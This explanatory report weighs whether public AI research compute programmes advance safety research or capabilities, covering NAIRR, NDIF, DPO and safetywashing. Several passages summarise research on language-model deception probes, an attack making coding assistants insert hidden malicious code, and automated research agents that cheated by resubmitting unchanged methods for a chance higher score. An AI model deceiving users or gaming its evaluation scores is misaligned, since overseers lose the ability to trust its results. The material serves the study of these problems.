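# Would public research compute advance AI safety research or accelerate capabilities?

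## What public research compute is and what the disagreement is about

Compute is the processing power used to train, run and study AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Researchers usually measure compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. Public research compute is compute that a government pays for or arranges and provides to researchers free or below the market price. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all run such programmes.

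The programmes exist because compute is expensive and a few companies own most of it. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier labs, run clusters that no university could buy. Supporters of public compute argue that it lets people outside those companies study how AI models work, test them for dangerous behaviour and look for ways to make them safer. Sceptics point out that the same machines can also produce better training methods and more skilled engineers, which can make AI more capable and available to more people.

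### Safety research and capability research

Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Here it mainly covers alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an output) and evaluation (testing what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it is dangerous). NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes an ordinary example of evaluation, in which doctoral students at the University of Utah used a publicly funded machine to test compressed language models (models shrunk to need less computing power) for accuracy, reliability, robustness and trustworthiness.

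Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less compute. In a typical small project, a student might try twenty mixtures of training text to find one that brings a model to the same test score in half the GPU-hours.

These labels describe a project's purpose, but its results can also serve other purposes. According to the NSF account of the Utah project, the tests may also speed up the adoption of compressed models. That would help small laboratories that cannot afford full-size models, and it would also make capable AI cheaper to use. The part of a safety project's results that also makes models more capable is called spillover.

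A good deal of public compute goes to neither safety nor capabilities research. Many users are scientists who want to use AI as a tool. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* includes one project that plans radiotherapy for cervical cancer and another that identifies crop pests. Compute that does not go to safety research is therefore not necessarily used to make AI more powerful.

### The American programme

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, runs the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Congress ordered a study of the idea in a 2020 law, and a task force worked on it from 2021 to 2023. NSF opened a pilot in January 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump later revoked the order, but the pilot continued, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*.

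Researchers, teachers and students in the United States can apply to the NAIRR Pilot, as can startups and small businesses. A full request requires a three-page proposal. A small starter award requires only a short project description, and applicants get an answer within two weeks, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025). After two years, NSF counted more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students among the users. By September 2026, it reported over 800 research projects.

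Much of the computing that NAIRR distributes does not belong to the government. Some of it is time on federally funded supercomputers at universities and national laboratories, and the rest comes from companies. NSF lists $24 million worth of computing from the chipmaker NVIDIA and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft, along with free access to commercial models. Companies can also stop donating, and a 2026 slide deck hosted by ISI, a computing institute at the University of Southern California, lists the NVIDIA, Amazon and Google clouds under the heading "On Pause".

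Two announcements in the summer of 2026 made the pilot more permanent. In August NSF launched a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, with up to ten hubs at first. The federal money will pay for coordination, technical staff and training, while NSF is looking to states, universities, philanthropists and companies to contribute the compute. In September it set up an operations centre for NAIRR at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the award is $35 million over five years, and the centre will run the application portal, support users and coordinate the suppliers. Neither sum is mainly for chips, so the amounts give little idea of how many GPU-hours researchers will get.

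NAIRR still has no statute of its own. The CREATE AI Act would give it one. In September 2024, Axios (2024) reported that an earlier version had cleared committees in both chambers and was ready for the floor, but it did not become law. Members introduced a new House bill in March 2025 and a Senate companion in April 2026. The House Science Committee approved the House bill 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026, the last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025). In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

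### The British and European programmes

The UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two machines. Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, in full service since July 2025, has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, and Dawn at the University of Cambridge has about 1,000 Intel GPUs. University researchers, public bodies and smaller companies can apply for time through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. The Conservative government announced the AIRR in 2023 and promised its new AI Safety Institute priority access. The Labour government shelved £500 million of planned spending on it in August 2024, but in its July 2025 Compute Roadmap promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. In January 2026 it announced a further £36 million for Cambridge, meant to increase capacity there sixfold.

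The EU's AI Factories are aimed more at industry. Each one combines a public supercomputer with a service that helps people train and adapt models. Startups and small companies have priority, but academic researchers can also apply. By October 2025 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for the EU and its member states, had selected 19 AI Factories. Some use machines that are already running, while others are waiting for new ones. The largest machine in the network is JUPITER at Jülich in Germany, inaugurated in September 2025, with about 24,000 GH200 chips. It also serves climate science, physics and other fields, so only part of it is available for AI.

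### How large the programmes are beside a frontier lab

Official capacity figures are hard to compare, because a chip's speed depends on how precise the arithmetic is. The British government rates Isambard-AI at about 21 "AI exaFLOPS", where one exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, put the machines of the American NAIRR pilot at 3.77 exaFLOPS in total. The British figure is more than five times as large, but it assumes 8-bit arithmetic, the fastest and least precise kind in common use, while CSET counted at a higher precision. Counting chips gives a more reliable comparison. CSET converted its total to roughly 5,000 H100s (NVIDIA's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024), and each of Isambard-AI's GH200s contains one GPU of the same generation, so the British machine and the American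 pilot are about equal in capacity.

| System | Approximate number of AI chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot machines | 5,000 (as H100s) | CSET estimate from the pilot's early period |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,400 | Official figure, 2025 |
| JUPITER, EU | 24,000 | Official figure, 2025 |
| Colossus, a single xAI site | 200,000 | Company figure, 2025 |
| OpenAI, all sites | More than 1,000,000 | Company forecast for the end of 2025 |

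On these numbers, the NAIRR machines provide about a fortieth as much compute as one xAI site. The three public entries together would provide about a sixth as much if AI researchers had full-time use of all of them.

The gap looks even wider when measured by the compute researchers receive. CSET estimated that the pilot had allocated about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total. At the conversion rate implied by CSET's figures, that is about 1.2 million hours on an H100. Colossus, with 200,000 chips of that class running at full capacity, would do the same work in about six hours.

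These estimates are rough, with errors in both directions. The NAIRR estimate is old, and newer machines have joined since. It includes all of Summit, a large machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that has since been retired, and the full capacity of Delta, in Illinois, although CSET noted that only part of Delta was open to NAIRR users. The company figures mix several generations of chip, and OpenAI's includes computers used to serve customers as well as those used for research. They also date from 2025, and the companies have kept building. An error of a factor of two either way would not be surprising, but the public programmes would still be far smaller than a single leading company.

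These programmes are too small to train a model that rivals the best commercial ones, so they cannot advance the frontier in the most direct way. They could still advance it indirectly, because a company can copy a new training method found on a few dozen chips and run it on a hundred thousand.

### What the programmes are officially for

NSF's four stated goals for NAIRR include both aims at issue in the disagreement. One goal begins "Accelerate AI", another is to "Advance AI interpretability, security and trust", and the remaining two concern training people and making better use of computing resources. NSF does not rank the goals in this list or say what should happen when they conflict.

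The CREATE AI Act would shift the balance somewhat, because it does not include safety among NAIRR's purposes. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), NAIRR would have three purposes: to advance AI research and research that uses AI, to develop AI skills in the workforce, and to expand the country's capacity for AI research. The bill mentions safety later, in the training for new users and in a duty to review the available resources for safety and security concerns. Safety research would qualify as AI research, but so would work on making models more capable, and the bill gives no preference to either.

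Backers of public research compute say it would both advance AI safety and speed up AI development. In *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), Senator Todd Young's office promises a focus on the "safety, reliability, and trustworthiness" of AI. Young, a Republican sponsor of the Senate bill, also argued that the United States could not cede leadership in AI to China. MacKenzie's *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee* quotes the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, welcoming the committee vote because bringing more people into the field "accelerates innovation". Someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast would see that as a reason to oppose the bill.

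The British and European programmes also have mixed aims. The UK government linked AIRR to safety in 2023 and has since presented it largely as a means to economic growth and scientific discovery. The European Commission wants the AI Factories to make European companies competitive, and it wants the resulting models to be trustworthy.

### Three questions that are often run together

People who ask whether public compute is good for safety may be asking any of three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

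The benefit to safety research depends on whether people outside the frontier labs have worthwhile experiments that they cannot run for lack of compute. Extra GPU-hours would help less if what they lack is experienced staff or access to the companies' unreleased models. The benefit also depends on allocation, meaning which people and projects receive compute.

Public research compute almost certainly advances capabilities to some degree, because the programmes aim to support AI research in general and to train people who will go on to work in industry. It can also advance safety research, and a large gain in safety research may outweigh a small gain in capabilities, though critics sometimes treat any capabilities gain as decisive.

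The most important question for policy, and the hardest to answer, is whether public compute would advance safety or capabilities more, relative to what would have happened anyway. The question comes from the idea of differential technological development, which holds that society should speed up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. Suppose a university group uses public GPUs to find a reliable test for deception in models two years before anyone else would have, while another group on the same machine finds a cheaper training method that a frontier lab was three weeks from discovering. The programme has then moved safety forward by two years and capabilities by three weeks. But capabilities could gain more if a company would have given the safety group free credits anyway, and if the published training method reached developers who would never have found it themselves.

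Even then, people who agree on the facts can disagree about how to weigh them. Little safety research happens outside the companies, so a modest amount of compute could increase it by a large percentage while adding a tiny fraction to the world's capability research. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether percentages are the right measure. If the danger is that dangerous capabilities will arrive before the safeguards against them are ready, the relevant measure is how many months the programme brings each forward, and a large percentage increase in a small field may bring the safeguards forward very little.

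## What more compute does for safety research outside the companies

A research group needs more than GPU-hours to produce a safety result. It needs a model worth studying and enough hardware to hold that model in memory. It also has to run experiments, and the findings must hold for the models that frontier labs deploy, whose internals outsiders usually cannot examine. Public compute provides the hardware and the processing time for experiments. How much it helps with the other steps depends on the kind of research.

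### What each kind of research needs

Evaluation can be very cheap, because the researcher mostly sends prompts to a model and scores the answers. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, cost about $24 at OpenAI's prices, assuming 10,000 short prompts and as many short answers. NAIRR has supported some related work in security testing. NSF describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that used NAIRR machines to test whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. The team found that such attacks were a real risk.

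Interpretability needs more access because the researcher has to read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and often has to change them to see what happens. Outside the companies, that means using an open-weight model, whose learned parameters (weights) anyone can download, and having enough GPU memory to hold those weights. At the usual precision each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes, or two 80-gigabyte chips. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte, according to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024). That takes more than a dozen such chips spread over several machines, and someone has to write the software that makes them work together.

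Alignment experiments usually involve further training, so researchers must be able to change a model's weights as well as read them. This can still take little compute on small models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), each attempt to fix a fault took about 30 minutes of training on one NVIDIA H200 chip, and most of the models had between two and seven billion parameters. At that rate, the study's 1,601 methods would need roughly 800 GPU-hours of training, less than 0.1% of the roughly 1.2 million GPU-hours that the NAIRR pilot had allocated, according to an early CSET estimate. Chen and colleagues warn, however, that some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and experiments on those will need far more compute.

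### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is the clearest example of public compute built for this kind of research. It keeps large open-weight models running on shared machines and lets researchers examine and alter the models' internals over the internet. Northeastern University runs it with a $9 million NSF award, according to *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, from NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. NCSA supplies the hardware. The main machine named in the project's paper is DeltaAI, a public cluster with 608 GH200 chips, while NDIF's *The Fabric* names the centre's Delta system.

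The argument for NDIF begins with evidence that interpretability researchers often study weak models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest open-weight model in each of 184 interpretability papers and rated it by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much better open models were available by then. The difficulty of running large models probably explains part of this. Some researchers may also have chosen small models because these are easier to understand, and a bigger cluster would not change that choice.

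To use NDIF, a researcher writes an experiment on their own computer with NNsight, a free extension of PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks. One example in the paper sets three neurons in a Llama model to a high value, which makes the model complete a sentence about truth with a word like "lie". Before any of this code runs, NNsight converts it into an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the points at which each one reads from or writes to the model's computation. NNsight then sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already in memory, split across several GPUs if it is large. Each GPU carries out the experiment on its own part of the model, and NDIF returns only the values that the researcher asked to save.

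This arrangement lets many people use one copy of a model at once, because an edit affects only the run that contains it, not the stored weights. On an ordinary supercomputer, each group would reserve its own chips and load its own copy. A private copy of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model would occupy at least nine of DeltaAI's chips even when nobody was running an experiment. In speed tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, loading time on a reserved machine grew almost in proportion to the size of the model, whereas NDIF users hardly had to wait. NDIF was faster for models of three billion parameters or more.

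NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists four models: Llama-3.1-405B, gpt-oss-20B, the much older GPT-J-6B and an image generator. Researchers can request others. Meta released Llama-3.1-405B, the largest of the four, in July 2024, so it is more than two years old. NDIF's service is free to researchers and teachers who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. A German team has tested a European counterpart on university machines in Erlangen, with advice from the NDIF group (*eDIF*, 2025).

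By April 2026 NDIF had counted 32 papers that used the service. Luikham, an independent researcher working alone, used it for a more recent paper, *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), which studied Llama-3.1-70B. In much research on deception in language models, researchers tell the model to lie and then look for traces of the lie in its activations. A deployed model that deceives its users does so without being told to, so Luikham asked whether the traces were the same in both cases.

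Luikham trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had 98% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on honest and on deceptive answers) when tested on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 89% on spontaneous deception. The difference was much larger when the probes also had to distinguish fabrication (stating something false) from omission (leaving something out). A probe trained on instructed lies then recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications, compared with 93% for one trained on spontaneous examples. A lie detector built only from instructed lies could therefore miss many of the spontaneous lies that matter.

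Luikham also altered the activations during generation, pushing them away from a direction associated with fabrication. This turned 97% of the model's spontaneous fabrications into honest answers when the direction came from instructed lies, and 86% when it came from spontaneous ones. Random pushes of the same size did so for 35%. The model seldom fabricated without being told to, so these percentages come from a small number of scenarios. Another language model judged most of the answers, and it agreed with a human on about 85% of fabrication ratings. The experiments covered only one model, so it is unknown whether a probe like this would work on a current commercial system.

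It is uncertain how much of this Luikham owed to public compute. Two or three rented chips would have held a 70-billion-parameter model, so the service mainly saved money and set-up work. It helps more when researchers want to study a model the size of Llama-3.1-405B, because few of them could assemble the hardware themselves.

### What Anthropic asked for, and what companies gave

Anthropic, the frontier lab that makes the Claude models, has argued for public compute since before the NAIRR pilot began. Jack Clark, a co-founder and then its head of policy, made the case to the House Science Committee on 6 February 2024, two weeks after the pilot opened, in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2024). He estimated that training a frontier model cost $1 million to $5 million in 2020 and $50 million to $100 million by 2022 and 2023. Before 2020 the cost was at most $100,000, which a university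 could raise through an ordinary grant.

Clark also explained why companies could not solve the problem by giving researchers access to their models. Anthropic already offered free or subsidised access, mainly to safety researchers, but every query costs the company money, and other companies may be less willing to pay. Training outside researchers also takes staff time. Companies also have to choose whom to help. Anthropic favoured safety research because it knew the field, but Clark admitted that the company could not tell whether this was the best use of its models. A public body could take over some of this work by choosing projects and teaching researchers to use the systems.

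Clark proposed that NAIRR provide, among other things, a large amount of compute "for studying the safety properties of existing large-scale systems". NAIRR could also run open models on its own machines and independently test their potential for misuse. But Clark also said in the same testimony that NAIRR should help American universities work "at the same scale as industry", under a heading about the government's capacity to develop its own frontier systems. A machine of that size could train frontier models as well as test them.

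About sixteen months earlier, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2022) had made a more modest request to the Senate Commerce Committee. Clark expected industry to keep defining the frontier and wanted academics close enough to it to check whether new systems were safe. NAIRR would work alongside testbeds, shared facilities with the data and tests needed to assess AI systems. To show what outside tests can achieve, Clark cited *Gender Shades*, a study that found harmful biases in commercial face recognition. NIST, the US standards agency, afterwards made its own tests more detailed. Clark added that Anthropic generally tried to use every outside test it could find. Publishing tests is therefore a practical way for academics to contribute to a frontier lab's work, even without access to the internals of its models.

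The companies' gifts to the pilot were small compared with these ambitions. Clark testified that Anthropic provided access to its models for research on climate change, but did not say what the access was worth. According to the Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* (2025), OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for using its models. That was a twentieth of the value of Microsoft's cloud credits. Such credits pay for evaluation through a company's ordinary service, and neither gift included the weights of a closed model.

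The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued that companies have the resources to study how their models reach decisions but tend to put products first, while universities have good reasons to do this research but lack the chips. It therefore wanted the government to fund NAIRR and make explainability one of the program's priorities.

### The British Alignment Project

Britain has taken a more targeted approach with the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) launched in July 2025 to fund alignment research specifically. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Total funding has reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers include Anthropic,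 Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several governments' research bodies.

The grants can pay for researchers' time as well as compute, and the announcement gives no separate figure for compute. If the first 60 projects received the entire £27 million, they would average £450,000 each. The true average is probably lower, since a second round was due to open in the summer. UK AISI doesn't mention Isambard-AI or Dawn in its account of the Alignment Project, despite the promise of priority access to AIRR, so grantees may be doing most of their computing on commercial clouds.

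The projects also differ widely in how much compute they need. Economists at Yale and MIT are using the theory of incentives to work out rules for controlling AI systems, which is largely mathematics. A Stanford team wants to test a new training algorithm "at meaningful scale", which requires GPUs. The 740 or so unsuccessful applications show that many researchers want to work on alignment and need money to do it, but not how many of them lack compute in particular.

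### Is compute the real shortage?

If safety researchers mainly lack good colleagues or good ideas, extra chips will do little for them. The best-known evidence for this view is a CSET survey, *The Main Resource is the Human* (Musser et al., 2023). More than 400 AI researchers in the United States answered questions in June and July 2022 (CSET, *Compute Survey 2022*) about what their projects had needed, what had held the projects back and what they would do with more funding.

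More respondents named talent than compute as an important factor in a project's success, and more would spend extra money on talent first. When researchers rejected a project altogether, they blamed a lack of data more often than a lack of compute. Academics used about as much hardware as people in industry, though they reported spending less on it. Most respondents chose grants as something government could usefully provide, and many also chose compute. *Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, later used the same survey to challenge the idea that compute is the main barrier to AI research.

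Compute appeared more important in other survey answers. Over three quarters of researchers cited a lack of compute as a reason for revising a project, according to *The AI innovation race*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. 59% thought compute had been the main driver of AI progress over the previous ten years, but only 40% expected it to be over the next ten. Researchers who are short of chips may continue with a smaller model and never count the project as abandoned. That would fit the finding that most interpretability papers study weak models.

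The survey also predates ChatGPT, and it covered AI researchers in general, including many who have no use for a large language model. Musser argued in a newspaper article that policy should suit the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models". That is sensible for a general research programme, but support for safety research should focus on those few models, because they are the ones safety researchers most need to understand. CSET also found that the heaviest users of compute worried most about not having enough.

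Since the survey, researchers have also begun using compute to automate some of their own work. Chen and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, built AI agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to fix ten known faults in small open-weight models, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and obedience to harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it and shared the result for the other agents to build on. On each of several tests, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The combined score was zero if any test showed no improvement.

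For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each designing a method. They covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage because they could learn from each attempt, while the humans submitted an idea once and could not revise it. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. But the agents' methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting the agents from a human idea did not change the result.

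An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day, although the GPUs for training are extra. For work of this kind, a shortage of researchers is therefore a reason to provide more compute. Some of that compute must be credits for a commercial model, because the agents ran on Claude. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* announced the release of the software that organises the agents, so a university with chips and credits could try the same thing.

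The agents benefited greatly from having an existing test for every fault that could score their work. Much of alignment research has no such test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research on these less measurable problems could contain systematic mistakes that neither humans nor other agents notice, leading developers to believe that an unsafe model is safe. The agents sometimes cheated even on measurable problems. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

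Current models are also poor at deciding which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimated that another human researcher would agree on 77%. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, and almost none of the models did clearly better than chance. A programme that bought chips and agents without paying experienced people to choose the questions could produce many results of little value.

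### Reaching models that companies keep closed

More chips do not give anyone access to a model whose weights a company keeps secret. In June 2022, Heim and Anderljung, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, advised the task force planning NAIRR. They predicted that companies would increasingly offer their best models only through an application programming interface (API), which lets a user send requests to a model on the company's machines. They therefore proposed letting researchers spend their NAIRR budgets on API access, even when the model was running outside NAIRR.

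This would address Clark's complaint about money, since the public would pay for the queries. The $24 study of GPT-3 suggests it would also be good value for evaluation. Heim and Anderljung also wanted NAIRR to host models, through an interface flexible enough for interpretability work and further training. To limit misuse, they proposed stricter review for projects that asked for more compute, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.

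Ordinary commercial APIs do not allow interpretability research, because the user sees only the model's answers. NDIF's software could in principle change that. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say a company could run a similar service on its own models while keeping the weights secret, and they encourage companies to do so. NDIF presents hosted access as a middle way between closed models, which concentrate knowledge in a few companies, and open models, which nobody can recall after release. For now, NDIF offers no access to closed models such as Claude.

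Unreleased models are even harder to access. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version. An outside group could use the same method on an open-weight model, but it could not have run this experiment however many public GPUs it had, because only Anthropic had the early version. Heim and Anderljung suggested that NAIRR could attract companies with payment, strong security and the public trust that comes from outside scrutiny, but each company would still decide whether to open its private models.

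## How the same compute can advance capabilities

A researcher who can load a large model, change its weights and run hundreds of experiments can use the same access to make the model more capable. Some projects on public machines aim to do this, while others begin as safety research and produce a method that also makes models more useful. The results of both can reach companies and other countries through published papers, open models and people who change jobs.

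People who worry that public compute could advance capabilities mostly argue in general terms. The most careful research on the argument is about safety work, training efficiency or limits on compute, and doesn't make a case against NAIRR, AIRR or the AI Factories in particular. No member of the House Science Committee voted against the CREATE AI Act. The worry also doesn't have to lead to opposition. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote one of the main studies of how AI capabilities spread, also advised the NAIRR task force on giving researchers access to models.

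### Projects that aim at capability

Public programmes deliberately support some capability research, as their official goals show. Small academic projects have already contributed to leading models. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traced the innovations behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Of the 36 innovations listed in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, seven came from academic researchers.

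One of the seven is FlashAttention (2022), which performs a central calculation in language models more efficiently without changing the result. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind it took 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 230 hours on a single H100 at CSET's conversion rate. The experiments for AdamW, a method developed in Germany for adjusting a model's weights during training, would take about seven hours. Barnett does not record who paid for the machines, but either project would have fitted easily into a public allocation.

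### Direct preference optimisation

Alignment research can advance capabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains a language model to give the kind of answers people prefer, which is one part of alignment. Developers have used it widely to make chatbots more helpful.

Before DPO, developers usually used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first trained a model on examples of good answers. They then had it write pairs of answers, asked people to choose the better one in each pair, and trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error) trained the language model to get higher scores. The process required running several models at once and generating text throughout training, and it was often unstable.

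A Stanford group found a way to do without the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed mathematically that a language model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a model that has already learned from good answers, and keep a frozen copy of it.
2. Give both models a prompt with two answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected.
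3. For each answer, divide the probability that the model in training gives it by the probability that the frozen copy gives it.
4. Adjust the model's weights so that this ratio goes up for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and repeat with the next pair.

In symbols, training reduces the following quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂)])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and q₁ and q₂ are the frozen copy's. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, usually 0.1 in the Stanford experiments, controls how closely the model must stay to the frozen copy. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63. The formula also produces larger corrections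 for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method that simply made preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, the model produced summaries that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

The experiments were small, using models of at most about six billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues do not report GPU-hours, but the compute for their dialogue test can be roughly estimated. The test used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 170,000 conversations. If each conversation with its two answers came to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), one pass through the data would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 would need about an hour at full speed, and perhaps several hours in a real training run. The whole study took more, since one test alone involved 22 training runs. A Stanford research centre supplied part of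 the compute, and a grant from the US Office of Naval Research supported the work. DPO predates the NAIRR pilot, so it shows only what a programme of that kind could produce.

DPO performed at least as well as reinforcement learning, the more complicated method. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each method's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the best result from reinforcement learning. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

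Other developers took a few months to adopt DPO. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open software when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023. By the autumn, developers had worked out which data and settings DPO needed, and open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 led many more groups to take up post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lambert noted in *Life after DPO* (2024) that DPO was also very simple to program and worked with existing training software. EleutherAI's *RLHF and RLAIF in GPT-NeoX* describes it as one of the most widely used methods of its kind, and the nonprofit developer Ai2 includes it in its open training code.

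Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model toward whichever answers people prefer. The model becomes safer if they choose answers that refuse dangerous requests, and more useful if they choose better summaries or code. DPO also made alignment experiments cheaper for researchers outside AI companies. Its wide use in chatbots therefore does not show that it did more for capabilities than for safety.

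### Separating safety gains from capability gains

A year before DPO, Hendrycks and Mazeika warned in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that when safety research trains models on user preferences, it can make them generally more intelligent, because "users prefer smarter models". This has mixed effects on safety, because a more intelligent model may make fewer mistakes but can also do more harm.

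Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore proposed that safety research should improve safety relative to capabilities, making models safer than ordinary progress would have made them. To check this, researchers would measure a method's effect on tests of both safety and general ability. The benefit is clear if safety improves and general ability stays the same, but if both improve, the effect on overall risk is uncertain. DPO's original tests cannot show whether it improves safety relative to capabilities, because they mostly measured which answers people or GPT-4 preferred, and those preferences mix safety with usefulness.

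Some researchers argue that they have to advance capabilities because certain safety problems appear only in more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers already have plenty of neglected problems to study and can wait for others to build the stronger models. Their argument favours using public compute to study existing models rather than to build new ones. But waiting leaves safety researchers less time to find a solution once a dangerous model exists.

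*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2024) later tested how well common safety benchmarks separate safety from capability. It first calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from their results on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. The paper put these results on a common scale, then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the combination of test scores that varied most across the models. Each model's capability score was its value on that combination. These scores accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and the small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

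Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship and −100% means the reverse order. They set up every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced models | 89% |
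| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer in conversation | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks on a model's safeguards | −28% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −50% |
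| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. By that standard, the first four benchmarks in the table are hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked general capability and training compute. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

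The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test because it also rewards correct answers. Another, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 20%.

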